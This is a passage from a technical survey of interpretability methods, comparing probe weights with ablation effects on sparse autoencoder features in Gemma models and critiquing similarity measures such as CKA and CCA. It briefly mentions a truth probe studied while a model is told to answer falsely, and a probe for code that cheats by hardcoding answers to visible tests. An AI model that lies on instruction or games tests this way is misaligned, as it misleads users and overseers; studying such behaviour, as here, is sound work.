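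In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's data, pooling all tokens hid a relationship between attention weights and contributions. Attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions across all tokens, but 44.9% when the first token of each text was excluded. The first token gets a lot of attention but contributes little, so including it made attention look almost irrelevant for every other token. These figures come from a linear regression, but pooling can distort a rank correlation in the same way.

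Ties matter because ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero. Suppose seven of ten units are at zero for both images, and the other three are active for both but in the opposite order. With average ranks for the ties, Spearman's rho is 0.93. The score is high because the same units are active for both images, even though the order of those units is reversed. That may be acceptable if a path means a set of active units, but not if the relative strength of those units determines the output. A correlation computed before ReLU has a different problem, because it depends on the order of negative values that ReLU then sets to zero.

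Correlations are usually weaker over a narrow range of values, because noise can easily hide small differences. Selecting items by their effect can even reverse a correlation's sign. Konda's comparison lists the ten positions with the largest patching effects, plus position 11 because of its high attention. Among the eight primes listed, the Spearman correlation between attention and patching effect is −0.34. But seven of the top ten positions are prime, compared with 31 of all 128, and primes also get more attention on average. The correlation over all 128 positions could therefore be positive, and its sign cannot be determined from this list alone.

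## Features a truth probe weights and features the model responds to: Gemma-2-9B

A trained linear probe assigns a weight to each unit it reads, and researchers often assume that the units with the largest weights matter most to the network. They can check this ranking by ablating the units one at a time.

### Do the units that a probe prefers matter most?

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested this on the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class of image, such as bookcases, they measured two properties of every unit. Its selectivity is its average activation for that class minus its average for other classes, and its magnitude is its average activation for all images. They sorted each layer's units by these two properties into a grid of 16 cells with equal numbers of units. They then trained a linear probe on each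 cell to recognise the class. Separately, they set each cell's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

The probes did best on the most selective cells, including those whose units responded much less to the class than to other images. But deleting units that responded less to the class did not make the network worse at recognising it. In all four networks, deleting the cell whose units were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco" never fell by more than 60 in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, deleting several other cells also did damage.

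Activity matters here partly because setting a unit to zero changes it by the amount of its activity, so ablating a weakly active unit does little, however selective the unit is. Hayne and colleagues compared cells with equal numbers of units, but the ablations differed in size.

In language models, the usual test of a ranking was to retrain the probe on only the top k units and report its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this score mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They ranked the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT for properties such as tense and gender, using three methods:

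- the size of a linear probe's weights
- the accuracy of a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, as it adds units one at a time
- the difference between a unit's average activations for each label, which needs no probe

They then tested both probes with each ranking, its reverse and a random order. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed order than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe often did better because it memorised words, the weakness that Hewitt and Liang detect with random labels.

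To test the rankings without a probe, they shifted each ranking's top units from their average for one label towards their average for another. An edit succeeded if the model's prediction kept the word but changed the property, as when "makes" became "made". For Spanish gender at layer 2, the ranking by average differences reached a 37% success rate with 50 units, the linear probe's ranking 29% with 50, and the Gaussian probe's ranking 25% with 80. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate at probing but usually came last in this test. The test favours the ranking by average differences, because the edit adds a multiple of those differences and so changes that ranking's units the most.

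The choice of intervention mattered even more than the choice of ranking. Shifting the 50 units that differed most between genders changed 49% of the model's predictions, while setting the same units to zero changed 1%.

### What a probe's weight measures

A probe may give a large weight to a unit that has no information about the property. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and another carries only the noise, x₂ = d. The best linear probe for s computes x₁ − x₂, so the two weights are equal in size, although x₂ is unrelated to s.

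*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) includes a constructed example in which an uninformative channel gets twice the weight of an informative one. The informative channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the best weighted sum of the two 0.92. The paper's remedy is to multiply the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the recordings, which in this example gives zero for the uninformative channel.

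The correction shows which channels vary with the property, but not which ones a network uses, because a network that itself computes x₁ − x₂ depends on both channels.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Individual units are awkward to rank because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe its two steps, which in slightly different notation are

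f = φ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation x into a long list f of feature activations, most of which the function φ sets to zero. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec, and an activation fᵢ that varies with the input. In the second equation, the decoder approximates x as a constant plus Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most, but these texts don't show how the feature affects the output. Arad and colleagues found that in Gemma-2, a family of open language models from Google, the features that detect particular words in the input seldom make the model produce those words.

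### Two rankings of the same features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the features of one SAE twice, once by their alignment with a truth probe and once by the model's sensitivity to them. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". They recorded the layer 20 activation at the prompt's last token and used an SAE with 16,384 features.

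The probe was a truth direction w from earlier work, taken from a regression that predicts activations from whether a statement is true and whether it is negated. Because the regression predicts activations from labels rather than the reverse, it should not produce the noise-cancelling weights that Haufe and colleagues describe. The projection onto w separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

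They rejected a logistic probe because its most important features depended on the penalty for large weights. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting they tried, but the probes with the strongest penalty and no penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 features.

The probe ranking follows from writing the probe's readout in terms of features:

w·x ≈ constant + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by |w·dᵢ|, which is how much the readout changes per unit of feature activation. They also ranked features by the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, which is how fast the model's True/False margin M changes when the feature's activation changes slightly. The margin is M = logit(True) − logit(False), where a logit is the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities.

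| Features taken from the top of each ranking | In both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The overlap is far above chance, so the probe's weights contain some information about what the model responds to. But almost nine in ten of the probe's top features are missing from the model's list. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.10, though this may largely reflect the order of thousands of features that matter to neither the probe nor the model.

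### Deleting the features

Tiwari and colleagues then deleted sets of features by subtracting Σ fᵢdᵢ from the activation and letting the model continue. "Shared" features were near the top of both rankings. "Probe-only" features were the probe's highest-ranked features that were not near the top of the model's ranking. Deleting 16 shared features flipped the answer for 13.0% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped 26.9%. Deleting probe-only features flipped 6.1%, and deleting random features flipped 1.0%.

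The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower in other runs. Over five random samples with 23 features in each set, the average effects of deletion were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. A stricter test used half of the statements to find the probe direction and rank the features, and the other half to measure the effects of deleting 28 features. The effects in that test were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% respectively, so shared features had about 1.4 times the effect of probe-only ones.

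Shared features also had a built-in advantage because their selection used the gradient of the True/False margin, and an answer flips when that margin changes sign. Testing on new statements doesn't remove this advantage, but the advantage can't be the whole explanation, since the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers.

After every deletion, the model still answered "True" or "False", so the deletions did not simply break its ability to respond, although a model that guessed at random between the two words would also pass this check. Deleting the shared set removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average, so the edits were fairly small.

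In a run with 800 statements, the model first answered "True" to 710. Deleting 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and 4 "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistent direction as a sign that the features are causal, but the split would have been about 80 to 10 even if both answers had been equally likely to flip, because the model had said "True" so often. The deletion also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model more honest.

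### Why alignment with the probe is a poor guide

Deleting feature i lowers the probe's readout by fᵢ(w·dᵢ). It lowers the model's True/False margin by roughly fᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂M/∂fᵢ. The probe ranking uses only w·dᵢ, so it ignores both how active the feature is and how the later layers respond to it. Three invented features show the difference:

| Feature | w·d | Activation f | Gradient g | Fall in probe readout | Fall in margin |
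|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 0.01 | 2.40 | 0.03 |

The probe ranking puts A first and B last, but B has by far the largest effect on the answer. A is well aligned with the probe but hardly ever active. C is active and has the largest effect on the probe's readout, but it has almost no effect on the later layers.

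Tiwari and colleagues trained a sparse mask to account for activation as well as alignment with the probe. The mask gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and is trained to reproduce the probe's readout while keeping the total weight small. Features that are both aligned and active therefore get high weights. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 features were among the 16 best aligned with the probe. The next table gives the results of deleting 16 features of each kind, averaged over five runs.

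| Features deleted | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in probe readout |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Taking activation into account raised the flip rate from 6.1% to 17.6%, without using any information about the model's output. Removing the whole probe direction from the activation flipped only slightly more, 18.1%. The result is therefore evidence against ranking features by |w·dᵢ|, but not against using probes to find influential features.

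At least some of the best-aligned features must have been active, because deleting them removed 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice as much as deleting the shared set. Inactivity therefore can't fully explain their poor result. The later layers probably respond to them only weakly, as with feature C.

The mask's features had the largest effect on both the probe and the model, so there is no general trade-off between moving one and moving the other. Comparing the shared set with the best-aligned features does suggest a trade-off, as does comparing it with the probe-only features. In the earlier experiment, the probe-only features changed the readout by 0.24, against 0.05 for the shared features.

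The success of the shared set is harder to explain. Tiwari and colleagues write that it retains only features that are both active and aligned, but neither of the rankings used to build it accounts for activation. They also say that it recovers two-thirds of the effect of the whole probe direction (12.1% against 18.1%). Yet deleting the shared features changed the probe's readout by only about 5%, so most of their effect on the model's answers probably comes through other directions.

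The number of features deleted doesn't reliably predict the effect either. The proportion of answers that flipped rose to 31% when the researchers had deleted 96 shared features, then fell to 10% at 126, because deleting the later ones pushed the margin the other way.

### Multiplying the gradient by the activation

The features with the largest gradients did badly for a similar reason to feature A. A gradient is the effect per unit of activation, and some features are barely active. Activation alone is also a poor guide to what deletion will do, and multiplying it by the gradient gives a better estimate. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Input Activations*, at layer 9 of the same model, on questions it had answered correctly. The model still got 91.8% right after they deleted the ten features with the highest average activation, but 51.2% after they deleted the ten with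 the highest product of activation and gradient.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, extended the comparison to GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma-2, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. For each prompt, they multiplied the gradient by the exact change that deleting a feature would make. This method correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where the deletion had any effect. A linear probe predicted this correctly in 17% to 35% of those cases.

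The probe's scores look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The scores are low mostly because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for every feature that was active only at earlier tokens.

Their test of feature selection avoids this scoring problem. They used some prompts to choose sets of up to ten features, then deleted those features on other prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the sets with the largest gradient-based predicted effects changed the answer's log-probability by an average of 2.165 standard deviations, compared with 0.028 for the sets with the largest probe weights. Deleting the probe's sets also made smaller edits, probably because their features were rarely active on the new prompts. But the gradient-based sets still had larger effects after the researchers divided by the size of the edit.

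### How far the result reaches

The Tiwari experiment covers one layer of one model, one probe and one task. Even within that task, deleting 16 shared features had uneven effects. It flipped 24% of answers to affirmative statements about Spanish–English translations, 14% of answers to negated statements about how to classify animals, and none to affirmative statements about how to classify animals. Guo and colleagues' work makes it more likely that probe weights poorly predict the effects of deleting features in other models, but they tested different tasks and a different kind of probe.

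Gradients also describe only the effect of a very small change, while deleting a feature may be a large one. When Guo and colleagues steered features by five times their maximum activation, the response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. Errors can build up when a researcher deletes several features at once. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed predictions implied that deleting either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both deletions made it less likely.

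Finally, any test on SAE features misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the truth experiment, the SAE captured most of the original activation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the two. The same method failed on another model, Qwen3-8B, with a probe for code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of that probe's margin survived in the reconstruction. Deleting the 50 features that a sparse mask selected flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the real ones. A researcher who checked only the reconstructions would have concluded that the probe depended on those features, when most of its signal was in the part the SAE left out.

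## Linear comparison of two sets of activations: CCA, CKA and similarity matrices

Researchers must choose a property, such as truth or tense, before they train a probe. They can compare two whole sets of activations without choosing one, because the comparison only tests whether the sets have the same structure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, list questions that such a comparison could answer, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same thing, and which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. Neuroscientists compare networks with brain recordings in a similar way. A high score does not by itself show that two layers, or a network and a brain, hold the same information.

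### Four measures and the differences they ignore

Suppose two networks receive the same n inputs. Let X be the table of activations from a layer of the first network, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for the second. We subtract each column's mean in both tables and write ‖X‖² for the sum of the squared entries of X.

Linear regression predicts every unit in X from a weighted sum of the units in Y. The score is the share of X's total variance that the predictions account for:

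R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

This score depends on which set is predicted from the other. If Y contains everything in X and something else, predicting X from Y gives a score of 1, but predicting Y from X gives a lower score.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the average squared correlation, (1/p) Σ ρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and p is the number of units in the narrower layer.

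Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of CKA is large when units in X covary strongly with units in Y. CKA also equals the cosine between two n × n tables, one per network, each listing the dot products between that network's activations for every pair of inputs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares pairs of inputs, but it uses distances instead of dot products (*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, 2025). *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which the score is Spearman's rho between the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances.

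| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Regression of X on Y | Any invertible linear change to Y; rotating X or rescaling all of it equally |
| CCA | Any invertible linear change to X or Y |
| Linear CKA | Rotating X or Y, or rescaling all of either equally |
| RSA with Spearman's rho | The same as for CKA, and anything else that keeps the distances in order |

An invertible linear change to a layer's activations can stretch some directions and shrink others. CCA ignores such changes, and there is a good case for this, because the next layer's weights can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues object that any measure that ignores them fails on wide layers, because it gives the same score to every pair of layers that each have as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also argue that the stretching carries information, because networks trained from different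 starting weights develop similar high-variance directions.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer in one network, a measure succeeded if it rated the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and mean squared CCA 10.6%. In transformers, however, every measure did reasonably well, and CCA was slightly better than linear CKA.

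### An example with one strong direction

Let a, b and c be independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three networks compute these activations:

X = (10a, b), Y = (a, b), Z = (10a, c).

X and Y hold the same information, and a linear probe can recover both a and b from either. Z has no information about b. The scores below are computed over the eight combinations of a, b and c.

| Measure | X and Y (same information) | X and Z (b is missing) |
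|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.714 | 0.9999 |
| Regression R², in either direction | 1 | 0.990 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSA with Spearman's rho | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The CKA of X and Y is (10² + 1²) / (√(100² + 1²) · √2) = 101/141.4, and the CKA of X and Z is 100² / (100² + 1²). CKA therefore ranks Z as the better match for X, while regression ranks Y higher. But regression is only slightly better at revealing that b is missing from Z, because b makes up just 1/101 of the variance in X.

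Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the directions in X and those in Y, but CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variance along both directions. Here the direction for a has 100 times the variance of the direction for b, so CKA gives its overlap 10,000 times the weight.

Copying a unit has the same effect on CKA as stretching it. If Y had 100 identical copies of a, its CKA with the original Y would also be 0.714. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a low linear CKA.

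### Testing the measures on BERT

Kornblith and colleagues tested only which layers matched. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore other changes (specificity). They tested CKA, several versions of CCA, and an older measure called the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain. The best version of CCA was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

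To test specificity, they compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, averaging over five pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model, so the differences between random initialisations were larger than those between layers. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes could distinguish layers four or five apart.

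To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the original and reduced activations exceeded the usual distance between two random initialisations. They also tracked how well a linear probe could still predict a sentence's sentiment. On BERT's last layer, the probe was 80% accurate before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

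| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70 |
| CKA | 97% | 63 |

Deleting 97% of 768 components leaves about 23. Ding and colleagues give a lower figure, saying that CKA misses changes outside the top ten components. By the time CKA detected a change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

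### Scoring similarity by rank correlation

Both tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark. They collected a set of activations and measured some ability f for each, such as a probe's accuracy. They took the activations A with the best f as the reference, then computed the distance d(A, B) and the difference in ability |f(A) − f(B)| for every other member B. A distance measure's score is the rank correlation between the two, given in the table as Spearman's rho.

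| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and starting weights | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT layer and starting weights | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Components deleted and starting weights | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Model's accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
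| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Model's accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Model's accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image network's layer and starting weights | Probe: 100 kinds of object | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image network's layer and starting weights | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Image network's starting weights | Model's accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

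The highest scores in the table all come from probes, so they show that the distances track what is linearly decodable, but not that they track what the network uses. High scores are also fairly easy to get in the first two rows, because probe accuracy changes a lot with depth. Just counting the layers between A and B might score well there too.

Only four of the nine rows use the model's own answers instead of a probe's. The most encouraging of these results comes from 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned (trained further on a task) from the same pretrained weights with different random seeds. Their accuracy on misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked those differences, even though Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences. PWCCA tracked them best, so some of its sensitivity to random seeds, which counted as a fault in the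 first test, reflected real differences in behaviour.

No measure got above 0.25 on the remaining three tasks that used the model's answers. The benchmark's total of 30,480 examples is a misleading guide to its breadth, because 26,600 of them come from the corrupted-image task, which reuses the same 100 networks across 14 layers and 19 kinds of corruption.

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes as the most consistent of the three. They illustrate its advantage with a simplified case in which two sets of activations have the same directions but different amounts of variance along them. CCA then gives a distance of zero however large the differences are. CKA depends mostly on the largest directions, while Procrustes gives more weight to differences in the smaller ones. But Procrustes makes the same mistake as CKA in the example with a, b and c, where its distance (on a scale from 0 to 2)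 is 0.45 between X and Y but only 0.02 between X and Z. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also describes tests in which no measure was consistently best.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

Ding and colleagues showed that CKA can stay high while a network loses information. It can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a set of activations with a copy in which some of the points have moved a long way in one direction. If a fraction q of the points, at most half, stays in place, CKA approaches

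(q / (1 − q)) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D,

where m is the mean of the points that stay and D is the effective number of dimensions. The same limit holds if those points move and the others stay. A single outlier is therefore enough. With 10,000 points, an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, and 100 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points are identical.

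They also tried this with the last hidden layer of a real image classifier, shifting the activations for all images of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero, yet the same linear classifier sorted both with over 90% accuracy.

In another experiment, they retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike under CKA, and 85.4% after they made them all look different. They also arranged the values so that a heat map of them resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin or a sword, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network whose layers all looked alike, they found that training had pushed part of one class far away from the other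 images, much as the formula suggests.

These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that some may not arise in many applications. But they also cite a natural case, in which a few dominant images caused the high similarity that earlier work had reported between later layers of large networks. CKA can also be high between very different networks. The early layers of a normally trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and those of a network that had memorised random labels. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the baseline apparently depends on the architecture and the layer.

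### Features with equal roles and unequal variance

This would matter less if important features reliably had high variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether they do with a small network that received 32 binary inputs and gave two answers. One was the value of a single input, and the other was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is much harder to learn. After training, the network got both right every time on new data.

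They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, using a regression that predicts the activations from the feature, the reverse of a probe. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The output step is linear, so a linear probe could decode both features perfectly, and the network used both in the same way.

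The gap in variance arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, which spreads the relevant variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of that feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

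If each feature occupies one direction, a hard feature with a tenth of the easy one's variance has about a hundredth of its weight in CKA. RSA was just as misleading, because it made a network trained on both tasks look very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

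The same problem could affect comparisons with brains. Neuroscientists often use the similarity between two people's recordings as a ceiling for how well any model could do. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains may compute the same feature in incompatible ways, so a model could reach the ceiling and still lack features that both brains use. The choice of measure also affects which brain areas look similar. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), switching from RSA to CKA raised the scores for one higher visual area and lowered them for early visual areas, although the two measures correlated at 0.91 overall.

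### Do large models converge?

The best-known claim based on such measures is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if their architectures differ or one processes text and another images. The evidence was that similarity scores between models rise with capability.

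Scores can also rise with the width of the layers, even when the activations have nothing in common. If two sets of activations are independent random numbers, with p units each and n inputs, their linear CKA is roughly p / (n + p). This is 0.95 with 4,096 units and 200 inputs, and 0.07 with 768 units and 10,000 inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) raises this problem for methods that use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another, one of which uses 200 inputs. A debiased version of CKA corrects this error.

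*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for two biases, one from model width and one from depth, since deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. It does this by comparing each score with scores from randomly permuted data. After this correction, the upward trends in CKA, Procrustes and a version of CCA largely disappear, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Larger models still increasingly agree on which inputs are closest to a given input, but not on how far away they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* presents this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, though it finds little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

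Agreement between models about which inputs are neighbours doesn't show that the models have learned something correct. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) studied pairs of networks trained on separate noisy samples from the same source. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. When the signal is as strong as the noise, this correlation is 0.17 if the number of training examples is half the number of input dimensions, 0.09 if it is 1.1 times that number, and 0.5 if it is twice that number. Adding data can therefore make networks less alike at first, then more alike. In their experiments, which also covered nonlinear networks and real data, more similar networks did not always generalise better.

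### Passing one network's activations into another

Model stitching tests similarity by running a combined network, in which a small trained layer, often linear, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network still performs well, the first network's activations contain the information that the second network's later layers need, in a form that the connecting layer can convert.

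Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, score a stitch by dividing the combined network's accuracy by the accuracy of the network that supplied the later layers. As with regression, the score depends on the direction. An early layer can always replace a later one in the same network if the connecting layer can compute what the layers between them compute. Replacing an early layer with a later one often fails because the later layer has discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and take the lower score.

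One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. When one layer's activations could almost perfectly reconstruct another's, stitching nearly always worked, with a ratio above 0.95. But stitching often worked even when reconstruction was poor, because two networks can keep the same information about the task and discard different details of the image. Pairs of layers almost always scored at least as well on sorting images into 20 broad categories as on sorting them into 100 narrow ones.

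In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA both closely tracked how well one set of activations could reconstruct the other after rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for RSA). CKA is therefore a fair substitute for reconstruction in these networks. But Almudévar and Ortega's proof that similar activations support the same tasks applies only to perfect reconstruction. X and Z in the earlier example reconstruct each other with an R² of 0.99, yet no connecting layer could make Z work in a network that needs b. Almudévar and Ortega's image classifiers may avoid this problem because the classes account for much of the variance. In one network's penultimate layer, Kornblith and colleagues found about ten directions shared between different training runs, matching the number of classes.

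*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA and stitching on images constructed so that one network's activations matched those for ordinary images, and found that the two methods could also differ considerably in practice.

Stitching intervenes on the second network, but it gives little evidence about what the first one uses. If the first network stores b without using it, and the second needs b for its answer, the connecting layer can extract b from the first network's activations and the stitch will work perfectly. A connecting layer trained on the task can also do some of the computation itself, just as a flexible probe can.

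### What a score says about information, and why it gives no effect

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect these measures to linear probes. One can give every input a random target value, fit the best linear probe for that target to each set of activations, and check how well the two probes' outputs agree. Linear CKA is the average agreement over many such targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, when the fitting penalizes large weights. CCA is the same average when the fitting penalizes large outputs instead. A high score therefore means that the two sets agree on a typical random target, which may be nothing like the property a researcher cares about.

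If CKA is 1, the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale on the inputs tested, so any property linearly decodable from one set on those inputs is equally decodable from the other. When CKA is below 1, regression gives a more useful guarantee. If Y predicts X with a given R², any direction in X with more than a 1 − R² share of the variance must be at least partly recoverable from Y. With an R² of 0.95, this guarantee doesn't cover a feature with 5% of the variance, such as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network.

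Stretching one direction or moving one outlier can produce a low CKA, so a low CKA doesn't show that information is missing. A low R² is more informative, because it shows that much of X's variance can't be recovered linearly from Y. But the unrecovered part may be irrelevant to the property in question, or Y may encode it nonlinearly.

None of these scores measures the size of an effect on the output, because they are computed from activations alone, without the weights that later layers apply to them. Suppose a network has activations X = (10a, b) and outputs b. Deleting b makes the output zero for every input, yet the CKA between the activations before and after the deletion is 0.99995. The CKA is only 0.01 after deleting a, which leaves every output unchanged. If the network outputs a instead, the two effects are reversed but the CKA values stay the same.

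## Linear comparison of two options: task preferences in Gemma-3-27B

The other kind of linear comparison scores two options instead of two sets of activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used it to study which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, chooses to do. Their probe predicted these choices fairly well, and steering along the probe's direction changed nearly all of them. The prediction and steering results agree much better here than they did for the truth probe on Gemma-2-9B.

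### From choices to a number for each task

Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. A "preference" here means only a tendency to choose one task over another. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They randomised the order within each pair because an option's position often affects whether a model chooses it.

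They then gave each task a utility, a number fitted so that the gaps between tasks match the model's choices. The method follows *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which treats each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 84% if the gap equals the denominator and 98% if the gap is twice as large. Fitting picks the means and variances that make the observed choices most likely.

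The 6,000 tasks form about 18 million pairs, so the researchers can test only a small fraction of them. They favour tasks with few comparisons so far and pairs whose estimated utilities are close, according to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project. With about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

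The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts a task's utility from a single activation, taken on Gemma at the marker that closes the user's message. Gilg and colleagues trained it on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set the penalty, and tested it on the remaining 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices.

### From one score per task to a prediction for a pair

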